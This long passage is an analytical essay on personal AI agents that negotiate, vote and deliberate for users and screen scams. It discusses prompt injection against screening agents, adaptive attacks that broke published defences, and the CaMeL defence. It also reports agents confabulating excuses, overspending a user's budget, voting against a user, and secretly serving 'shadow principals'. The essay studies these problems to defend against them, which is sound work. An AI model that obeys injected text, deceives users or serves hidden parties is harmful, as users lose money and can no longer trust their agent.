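Both titles refer to the economist Ronald Coase, who studied transaction costs, the costs of making a deal apart from the price itself. The two sides have to find each other, learn what the other would accept, negotiate, and check that both keep to the terms.

Suppose a nurse works nights and sleeps on Tuesday afternoons, when her neighbour practises the drums. A quiet afternoon is worth \$30 to her, and moving his practice to the evening would cost him \$10 in inconvenience. Any payment between \$10 and \$30 would leave both of them better off. But if arranging it costs each of them \$15 in time and awkwardness, they would spend \$30 to gain \$20, so he keeps drumming. A deal is worth making only if

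$$B - C > T,$$

where $B$ is the benefit to one side, $C$ is the cost to the other, and $T$ is what the two sides spend on reaching the agreement. If their agents can arrange it for \$1 each, the neighbours gain \$18 between them.

Krier applies this to much larger groups. A delivery truck's agent would see a charge for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pay the residents or take another route. If a woman in labour needed to get to hospital, the residents' agents would drop the charge. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could agree at once on a joint price for accepting more pollution, which those people could never organise without them.

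An agent also uses computing power instead of its user's time. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the agent can therefore bargain with many landlords at once and start more than a year before the user wants to move in.

They also expect agents to make better matching procedures practical. In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and this repeats until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. In the final matching, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches, and applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences. Few markets use the procedure because it needs a full ranking from everyone, but agents could write those rankings. The guarantee covers only the rankings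 submitted, so if an agent misjudges what its user wants, she may still prefer an employer that would have taken her.

### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

Who pays in a bargain depends on the rights each side starts with. If the drummer may play whenever he likes, the nurse has to pay him to stop playing in the afternoon. If she has a right to quiet, he would have to pay her at least \$30 to play then, and it is worth only \$10 to him. He practises in the evening either way, but she pays only in the first case. Krier accepts that somebody has to choose these starting rights politically, and that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute too cheaply because she needs the cash. He would therefore settle some questions by equal votes instead of money, and subsidise basic agents for people who can't afford them.

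Krier's solution to holdouts is less convincing. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, so any one of them can hold out for more money. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a club, in which each privately enters the lowest price they would accept and the software makes the developer a single offer. He argues that honesty would be the best strategy because everyone receives the same price, so inflating your figure only risks losing the deal.

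But if everyone has to agree, the most reluctant homeowner's figure sets the common price. Suppose nine homeowners would accept \$5,000 each and the tenth would accept \$20,000. The club asks for \$200,000. If the tenth enters \$30,000, the club asks for \$300,000, and if the developer can afford that, the tenth gains \$10,000 by lying. Krier would also make people who habitually name very high prices pay a regular fee based on the price they claim. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge a resident who really values her home that highly.

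The same problem arises between two people. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Each side gains by hiding the worst price it would accept, and sometimes both hold out so long that they lose a worthwhile deal. Agents can exchange offers faster than people can, but a loyal agent has the same reason to hide its user's limit.

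Loyal agents can also harm their users as a group. Suppose 100 people are looking for work, there are 50 vacancies, and each employer has time to read ten applications. If everyone applies for the five jobs that suit them best, and the applications are spread evenly, employers read every application. If every agent applies for all 50 jobs, each employer receives 100 applications and reads ten at random. Each person still has about five applications read, but mostly for jobs that suit them less. Someone who still sends only five applications can expect an average of half an application to be read, so no agent can help its user by applying for fewer jobs.

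Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, and expect platforms to respond by charging for messages or limiting them. Either step would bring back some of the difficulty of sending messages that agents had removed. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve, and show that when each person makes their own best choice, the result can be bad for everyone. They propose mediators that change each side's incentives.

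Easy search is also useless if an agent doesn't compare the offers it finds. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that agents in a simulated market strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained more by replying quickly than by making a better offer.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, the company set up a week-long market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with a \$100 budget. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings in a Slack channel, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic doesn't think people should deploy agents this way outside an experiment.

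The company ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees didn't find out which until they had answered a survey about all four.

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. They rated the deals about 4 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 favours neither side, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

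The mixed markets showed what the stronger model was worth:

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | \$2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | \$2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher, not statistically significant |
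| Perceived fairness of each deal | Almost identical (4.05 and 4.06) |

In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for \$65 when represented by Opus and \$38 when represented by Haiku. Items sold for about \$20 on average, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% or 13% per deal, or \$14 over the week at about five trades per person. Anthropic notes that the estimate may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

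Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Its ranking test is weak evidence for this because the sample was small. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If 61% of people prefer the Opus results, a test would need about 170 people to detect that reliably. The fairness ratings are more persuasive, because they were nearly the same for both models. The employees had also seen the results of all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer sees only the deal her own agent made, so she is even less likely to notice.

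Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help. Aggressive sellers' items went for about \$6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about \$26 more in their interviews, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. Anthropic didn't assign these instructions at random, so the test could have missed a small effect, but a larger contest supports the same conclusion. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and warm agents reached more deals and got more value from them. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use negotiating agents with their suppliers.

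One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how well Claude had guessed his taste from a short interview. But the agent didn't know he already had that snowboard, and asking him one question before paying would have prevented the mistake.

Another employee's agent was arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and explained a delay by saying life had been busy since moving into a new place. Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. This is a particular risk for a guardian angel, which speaks as its user by design. Other people will take a made-up excuse for the user's own, and she may have to keep up the story.

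The employees were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and nobody was trying to cheat them. Practical Ecommerce adds that most online purchases have fixed prices, which leaves an agent nothing to negotiate.

### Unequal agents

Project Deal suggests that the model matters more than the instructions. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, found nearly the opposite. Each participant wrote instructions for an agent to buy a used Toyota Camry and for an agent to sell one, and could test them as often as they liked. The seller could trade the car in for \$18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for \$22,000, so each pair of agents had \$4,000 to divide, or nothing if they failed to agree. Participants all had the same goal, because their bonuses depended on how much of the \$4,000 their agents won.

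The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation. The agents had no information about these characteristics, so they could affect the outcome only through the wording of the instructions. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those between human negotiators, so the agents weren't just reproducing their users' usual advantages. The wording explained 63% of the variation, while better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency".

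The two studies may disagree because they collected instructions differently. Anthropic's employees answered an interviewer's questions, and Anthropic used the answers to write the prompts, which probably evened out differences in skill. Imas and colleagues had people write a whole strategy themselves. Anthropic also tested only the instructions' aggressiveness, one of many ways they can differ. If the collection method explains the disagreement, a good interview would protect inexperienced users better than a blank text box. A developer could test that by giving the same people both.

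A guardian angel might reproduce more of its user's traits than these agents did. A man who never asks for a pay rise has years of emails in which he accepts the first offer, and an agent trained on them would learn to accept it too. To meet Gwern's demand for higher quality than the original, the agent would have to bargain better than the man does. He would probably welcome that, provided it didn't embarrass him in front of his employer.

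Estimates of how much a weak agent costs its user differ widely. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations, compared with about 12% in Project Deal. On \$10,000 of negotiated purchases a year, that would be a loss of \$200 or \$1,200. Krier expects the gap to close as agents become cheap, just as a billionaire's phone is now no better than anyone else's. But Shahidi and colleagues point out that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes of the deal. Krier's subsidies could give everyone the same model, but users would still differ in machine fluency.

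Agents can also benefit people who don't use them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that when group members had agents bargain for them, the other members received better offers. It also found that people often don't use a highly capable agent available to them. For now, this reluctance may limit the benefits more than the agents' ability does, since *PieArena* (2026) reports that the best models already negotiate at the level of MBA students.

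### Voting for people who don't vote

Company shareholders are a natural early test for agents that vote, because they face hundreds of proposals a year and mostly ignore them. People who invest through mutual funds usually leave the voting to the fund's manager, who doesn't know what they want. Vanguard ran a pilot that let such investors choose a voting policy from a short list, and only 2% of those eligible took part. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns their views and votes on every proposal. The fund would then estimate its investors' support as

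$$\text{support} = \sum_i v_i \, \pi_i,$$

where $v_i$ is investor $i$'s share of the fund and $\pi_i$ is the probability that this investor would vote yes.

The proposal allows the fund to round each investor's probability of voting yes to a yes or a no before adding them up. Suppose the representatives know so little about 1,000 equal investors that they give each a 55% chance of voting yes. The formula gives 55% support without rounding and 100% with it. Digital twins tend to give answers that are too alike, and rounding can exaggerate this, so a fund should keep the probabilities.

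Even independent errors distort a vote. Suppose 60% of a large group supports a proposal, and each agent has a 62% chance of voting as its user would, the average in the Stanford voting test. The agents will report about 52% support, which is still a majority but a much narrower one. If the agents share a bias, the result can flip, and adding more voters won't correct it.

Large investors have already begun to delegate. Hall, who taught the Stanford class, writes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, to vote \$7 trillion of its clients' assets. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market for such advice. Hall built an imitation of ISS that agreed with its real recommendations on over 90% of 35 proposals. The agreement rate changed noticeably when he made small changes to the instructions,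 such as stressing "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value". Whoever writes the instructions therefore has some of the influence the advisers had. Hall also worries that a few AI systems could control most votes, and that people would then write proposals to suit those systems. His own personal delegate voted as he would have on a difficult proposal about Microsoft, but it voted differently after he altered the text to mislead it.

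### Agents that deliberate

Agreeing on what a group should say is harder than voting yes or no. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents work out group statements for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views. It checks the open discussions at intervals she has chosen and joins those it thinks it knows enough about. It writes an opinion for her, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks everyone's proposals. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and can still choose one when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When Low and colleagues analysed the site, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

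To see whether the agents expressed different views, the researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that people ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. Opinions from agents with longer profiles were no more distinctive and, if anything, were slightly more similar.

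This fits the evidence that digital twins are too alike, and suggests that a model's own view of a topic appears in its output when the user hasn't discussed that topic. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may hold more unusual views than those who don't. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree, but nobody asked the users whether the opinions matched their own.

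Interviews can push opinions too. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) gives the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. The parent favours the ban when asked about children's mental health but opposes it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten discussions and two AI judges. For each group statement, the judges estimated whether each agent's user would prefer it to a plain one written by a single model from all the opinions. They also rated how easily somebody could act on the group statement, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

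| How the group statement is produced | Preferred to the plain statement (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Ease of acting on it (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's ranking of agents' proposals | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| The plain statement | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both widely representative and easy to act on. A statement that specifies a deadline or who must pay will lose some supporters, so vague statements rank higher. The estimated loss depends on which model is the judge. With GPT, a specific statement loses most of its support, while with Claude it scores almost as representative as Habermolt's own. Only the users could settle which estimate is right. The researchers suggest rewriting the winning statement to be more specific, and the group would then need to approve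 the new version.

Users can edit everything their agents write, and the site recalculates the result when they do. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site ever revised one, even though the site sends a weekly email about the action that looks most likely to misrepresent the user. The others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys think people had little reason to check because the discussions didn't decide anything.

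When a user did correct her agent, the correction usually reached its memory and affected its future opinions. Similar opinions it had already given didn't change, so a more active agent leaves its user more to correct by hand. The site also had no way to distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change in the user's own view. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which it was, and storing the agent's memory as separate entries, each linked to the opinions it influenced.

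Low and Duys accept that predicting a person's view doesn't give an agent a mandate to speak for them. They also accept that people learn by arguing, and miss that chance when an agent argues for them. Their case is strongest for decisions that a person would otherwise have no part in.

### The Stanford legislature

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how the students in the Stanford class then put their agents in a simulated legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens and voted on three shareholder proposals that had divided the class. It could make speeches and pay other agents to change their votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote. The students could read their agents' reasoning but couldn't intervene.

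One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student said he would have wanted this. Nobody had told the agent to trade votes by importance, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been luck. Another agent voted against its student on every proposal and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she had taught it her opinions but not how strongly she held them.

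Many agents also paid others that were already voting their way. Paying for a vote, like asking a question, is useful only if it changes what happens. With 30 voters, a proposal needs 16 votes for a majority, so one more vote decides the result if it has 15 but makes no difference if it already has 18.

This was a single run, and the tokens had no value outside the game, so the agents had little incentive to spend them wisely. The students had also trained their agents only to predict votes, a much narrower task than representing someone in a negotiation.

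### Intensity, trades and limits

A representative has to know how much its user cares about each issue. Suppose three people vote on two proposals, and the numbers show how much each person would gain or lose if a proposal passed:

| | Proposal X | Proposal Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −2 |
| Ben | −2 | +10 |
| Cara | −3 | −3 |

If everyone votes on each proposal separately, both fail by two votes to one. If Ana and Ben agree to support each other's proposal, both pass, Ana and Ben each gain 8, and Cara loses 6. An agent that knows only that Ana favours X and opposes Y can't tell whether she should accept this trade. If she valued X at +2 and Y at −10, she would still favour X and oppose Y, but she would lose 8 from the trade.

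In general, the agent should accept a trade only if

$$\sum_k w_k \, \Delta_k > 0,$$

where $w_k$ is how much the user cares about issue $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is how much the trade changes the chance that she gets her way on it. A trade that serves both users can still harm everyone else. If Cara stood to lose 10 on each proposal, the deal would cost her 20, which is more than Ana and Ben gain together.

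The agent could learn these weights by asking its user to divide 100 points among the issues, or by asking whether she would give up two issues to win a third. She has no reason to exaggerate to her own agent, but the agent has a reason to exaggerate to others. Krier would discourage this by making people pay for what they want, but a rich person can then outbid a poor one who cares more. Giving everyone the same number of tokens avoids that, provided the tokens are worth something.

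Users have some commitments that their agents should never trade away. A user might never want her agent to support cutting her colleagues' pensions, for example, whatever it gets in return. Giving the issue a very large weight doesn't guarantee this, because enough small favours would outweigh it. The agent needs a fixed limit, and something besides the model has to enforce it. Stanford HAI describes an agent that spent \$900 on an iPhone when the buyer's budget was \$500. A payment system that refused anything over \$500 would have stopped it. The Stanford legislature's software already enforced every deal, so it could have blocked deals that crossed a student's limits in the same way.

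## Protecting the user from scams, persuasion and hidden instructions

A personal agent can read its user's messages, offers and news before she does. It can deliver a message, deliver it with a warning, hold it while checking something, or refuse it. Gwern's great-aunt relies on her daughter to screen phone calls in this way. Gwern wants a guardian angel to screen everything that reaches its user, including campaigns in which several fake sources vouch for one another.

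### One email, step by step

In October 2026 the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack received an email praising his book, from a Gmail account in the name of the bestselling author David Epstein. The greeting, "Hi, Poldrack", was slightly odd, but he answered in case the message was real, and another email arrived overnight. A scammer was using a language model to run the exchange, and Poldrack (2026) describes in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* how he became fairly sure that no human was writing to him.

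An agent screening this email would first check the sender. Anyone can open a Gmail account under any name, so the agent would look for earlier messages from Epstein and compare the address with the contact details on his website. Signs of AI writing wouldn't prove much, because plenty of honest people now write with AI. The sender's purpose would be better evidence, but a scammer may hide it for several messages, and Poldrack calls working out the angle and the method "quite an adventure". The agent could deliver the email with a note that the sender's identity is unconfirmed, and offer to ask Epstein through his website. If Epstein says he didn't send it, the exchange ends. If he doesn't reply, the agent keeps following the thread and holds any message that asks for money, documents or a move to another app.

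Filters that look only for harmful content miss romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks winning someone's affection and then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested popular safety filters on these conversations. The filters caught none of them, because friendly messages look harmless. An agent that reads the whole thread and knows that its user has never met the sender has more evidence to judge by.

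It will still raise false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 messages from strangers is fraudulent, and the agent flags 95% of those and 1% of the honest ones. The chance that a flagged message is fraudulent is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087.$$

More than nine out of ten flagged messages are legitimate, so an agent with this level of accuracy shouldn't delete what it flags. Holding a legitimate message for a day while the agent checks the sender does much less harm than deleting it.

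### How persuasive AI is

Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record \$15.9 billion and cites estimates of more than \$500 billion a year. These totals cover all scams, whether or not they involved AI. One man in the story lost \$800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting scam operations and found that these operations already use language models widely. In one operation, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust by text, which a model can do. The researchers also had 22 people chat for a week with a human operator and a language model, telling them that both were people. The participants complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human's. With so few participants, the size of the gap is uncertain,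 but the model was clearly at least as effective as the human.

A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI changed people's minds more than experts did. In most of the conversations, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, moved ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

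The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in a short time. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. People could barely tell when it was making things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a scammer only needs the effect to last until the victim sends the money.

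A screening agent could remove some of this advantage by checking the main claims in a stranger's messages before delivering them once a day. Shortening the messages wouldn't be enough, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and a good summary keeps the claims.

Persuasion is much weaker when people haven't agreed to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign that AI had changed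 votes in the 2026 American midterm elections. One campaign had chatbots text voters, and only 1.7% replied.

That is reassuring about elections, but less so about fraud. A campaign has to persuade a large share of voters, whereas a scammer who texts a million people and gets the same response rate has 17,000 conversations in which to attempt the fraud.

### What a warning should tell the user

A label saying "AI wrote this" probably won't protect the user. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such labels don't make messages less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) found that people argued less, and changed their minds more, when they thought they were talking to an AI. All the participants were in fact talking to a language model. Many saw little point in arguing with something whose opinion they considered fixed. A user might defer to her own agent for the same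 reason, even when it wrongly accuses an honest sender.

Telling people what a sender is trying to do can help protect them from persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuaded people less when a notice disclosed their intent to persuade. One version showed the chatbot's instructions word for word. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning before the conversation also helps. A personal agent could tell its user, "This person seems to be leading up to an investment offer", but it would have to infer this because scammers don't publish their instructions.

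The agent shouldn't shield its user from every attempt to change her mind. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The agent should let through an honest charity appeal, however well an AI wrote it, and news that contradicts her politics, unless she has asked the agent to leave such news out. Gwern's principle of mental sovereignty also supports this, since it forbids steering the user in a direction she didn't choose.

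If a false claim gets through, the agent can correct it afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for conspiracy theories. This increased people's belief in them, and later corrections reversed the increase. A correction can't undo a bank transfer, so the agent should check requests for money before the user sees them.

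### Do AI helpers reduce losses?

The evidence that they do is thin. Researchers have mostly measured whether people recognise a scam, not whether they lose less money.

Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tested a tool that uses a language model to privately show a user what a scammer would probably write next while she chats with a stranger. If the stranger's messages keep matching the predictions, she has reason to be suspicious. The tool helped people detect scams, especially fake job offers, but the people most at risk were often the least receptive to it.

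*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which people followed a simulated scam call, with or without alerts from an AI, and reported whether they intended to hang up. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) found that role-playing scams with an AI made older adults better at spotting the signs of fraud, though this was training beforehand, not help during a scam.

Recognising a staged scam is also easier than refusing someone after weeks of affection. Tan and colleagues cite cases in which bank employees failed to talk customers out of paying probable fraudsters. An agent's warning could fail too. The user might do better to decide in advance, while calm, that any payment over \$1,000 to a new recipient will wait two days and that her daughter will hear about it.

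### Messages aimed at the agent

Screening creates a new risk, because the agent reads messages that its user would have deleted unopened. Some of these may contain prompt injection, which is text meant to instruct the agent rather than deceive the user.

Computer scientists would recognise this as a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected folder so that it could record usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One of them gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it didn't check on whose behalf it was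 using that permission.

A personal agent has far more authority than a compiler. A stranger's email has no authority, but if the agent obeys an instruction in it, the stranger temporarily gains access to everything the agent can use. Meta's support bot failed in a similar way when it used its power to reset passwords on behalf of hackers, which gave them other people's Instagram accounts.

Even a low failure rate is dangerous when attackers can keep trying. If each hostile message has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one in 100 works is

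$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Real attacks aren't independent of each other. Gwern points out that an attacker can replay a successful attack against a model whose weights don't change. An agent that trained on its mistakes might resist repeated attacks, but if it also trained on the hostile messages, an attacker could permanently alter its behaviour. Training it to predict only its user's words is therefore a security measure as well as a way to preserve her style.

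### An agent that knows whose it is

Gwern blames much of this weakness on the assistant's character, which is designed to serve anyone. A guardian angel, whose identity comes from its weights rather than a prompt, can consider whether an action makes sense for its user. For example, if she has no connection with Russia and doesn't do security research, she has no reason to email her passwords to a Russian address. Gwern speculates that such an agent would treat an email as "simply data", much as a person can read a phishing email without feeling obliged to obey it.

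A LessWrong commenter agreed that a guardian angel would ignore a stern order to send out passwords, but expected attackers to switch to text that seems to tell the agent something about its own personality or values. The agent might be fooled by such text as easily as today's assistants are by orders. The commenter saw any character as a thin layer over a base model that continues whatever text it is given, so replacing the character wouldn't remove the weakness.

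This reply is more worrying because Gwern's guardian angel is supposed to keep learning who its user is. Gwern's argument is also much stronger for absurd requests than for ordinary ones. A user might well answer a message that appears to come from her accountant and asks for last year's tax return. People know who they are and still fall for phishing, and a faithful copy may fall for the same messages. Gwern's great-aunt doesn't trust herself to spot scams, so an agent that emulated her would be a poor substitute for her daughter.

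An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would build three agents from the same base model and give them the same tools and tasks. The first would be an assistant with a written profile of the user, the second would be fine-tuned on the user's data but still speak as an assistant, and the third would be fine-tuned on the same data to emulate the user. If the emulation alone resisted attacks, the likely reason would be its identity, since the second agent would have learned from the same data. The researchers would count successful attacks, completed tasks and legitimate requests that each agent refused.

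The attackers would also need to know each design and have time to adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences. The tests Gwern has planned for the first prototype measure its writing, so they won't show whether it resists attackers.

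### Separating reading from acting

Developers can instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what a fooled model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this. One model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads emails and documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks this against a set of rules before each action.

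For example, a user might ask the agent to send Tom the notes from Tuesday's meeting. The plan is to find the notes, look up Tom's address and send the email. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads them. The instruction might still change the address, but a rule can require that every address come from the user's contacts.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, while a system without the protection completed 84%. The user loses about one in twelve of the tasks her agent could otherwise have done, which seems reasonable for an agent with access to her bank account.

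The guarantee is only as good as the rules, which somebody has to write. A rule that requires the user's approval adds to the requests she may stop reading. The design is also awkward for open-ended jobs such as "deal with my inbox", where the agent can't decide what to do until it has read the messages. And it doesn't stop a scammer from deceiving the user herself with an email that contains no hidden instructions.

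For screening messages, a simpler design is enough. The developer gives the part of the agent that reads strangers' messages no access to passwords, payments or outgoing mail, so it can only sort messages and attach notes. An attacker who fools it can get a scam into the user's inbox or keep an honest message out, but can't spend her money. A separate part can spend money, but acts only on her requests. That part could still emulate her as Gwern proposes, so the developer can use both defences. But the limits on access should come first, because they work even if Gwern's speculation is wrong.

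### A weaker agent against a stronger attacker

Other LessWrong commenters doubted that personal agents could keep up with the best models. Gwern's planned prototype uses a fairly small model, while an attacker can use the strongest one available. If the outcome depends on which model is smarter, the user loses. She may also lose when a weaker agent negotiates for her, but a scammer can take her savings, while a worse deal on something like a folding bike loses her only a few dollars.

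Gwern proposes upgrading the underlying model periodically and relying on "the defenders' advantage", which the essay doesn't explain. Upgrades are necessary, and keeping the user's data in a log makes them easier. But attackers upgrade too, so upgrades can at best stop the gap between attackers and the agent from growing. An agent that gets a new model once a year will spend much of that year facing attackers with newer ones.

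Private knowledge is more useful. If a caller claims to be the user's grandson, the agent may know that her real grandson is on a plane until six and never calls her Grandma. Even a smarter attacker can't deduce these facts, but it can collect them. One former scam worker told Gressel and colleagues that the job was to learn a target's family background, hobbies and daily schedule in the first few conversations. The agent therefore loses some of its advantage with every friendly reply. It should warn the user about what her replies reveal, and it should avoid long conversations with suspicious strangers itself, since an attacker with a stronger model does best in those.

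Some checks don't depend on the agent's intelligence. If a message claims to come from the user's bank, the agent can call the number on the back of her card. However persuasive the message is, it can't change what the bank's employee says. A weak model can make that call as well as a strong one, provided the attacker hasn't also taken over her phone line. But many claims can't be checked this way, such as a new friend's declaration of affection or a prediction about a share price.

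Labels showing where content came from can also backfire. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a finding from NIST, the US standards agency, that people trust even authentic content less when a label marks its origin as incomplete or falsified than when it has no label. An agent that marks every unfamiliar sender as unverified could make its user suspicious of people she would be glad to hear from.

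The user can also refuse contact, which works against an attacker of any strength. Let $v$ be the value to her of an average message from a stranger, $q$ the chance that it leads to a loss, and $L$ the size of that loss. Accepting such messages makes sense only if

$$v > qL.$$

If one in 10,000 messages leads to a \$20,000 loss, each message costs the user \$2 on average, which is more than most of them are worth to her. If the agent's checks reduce the risk to one in 100,000, the average cost falls to 20 cents, and it becomes worthwhile for her to hear from recruiters and old classmates again.

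When Gwern's great-aunt let her voicemail fill up, it kept out scammers, but also Gwern, who wanted to borrow her driveway. Gwern eventually reached her by phoning the great-aunt's daughter. An agent could offer honest strangers a similar route by accepting messages from anyone whom one of the user's contacts will vouch for. A scammer could try to deceive the daughter too, but would first have to find her and know enough about the family to convince her.

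## Keeping the agent loyal to the user

An agent can resist every scammer and still book its user the wrong hotel because its developer earns a commission there. Defences against outsiders don't prevent this, because the developer built the agent.

### Who else the agent may serve

The company behind an agent trains it and can change its instructions at any time. Platforms decide which apps and shops it can reach, and sellers may pay for a place in its recommendations. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals". An agent that quietly favours one of them while appearing to work for its user is a "double agent". Search engines have the same conflict of interest, but they show the user a page of results to choose from, whereas a personal agent may make the purchase itself and show her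 only the receipt.

Stocker and Lehr expect the pressure on agents to grow, because advertisers pay for human attention. If agents do the browsing, nobody sees the advertisements on a shop's website, and advertisers may spend the money on influencing agents instead. Stocker and Lehr add that the better an agent serves its user, the more she trusts it, and the more she can lose if it stops serving her.

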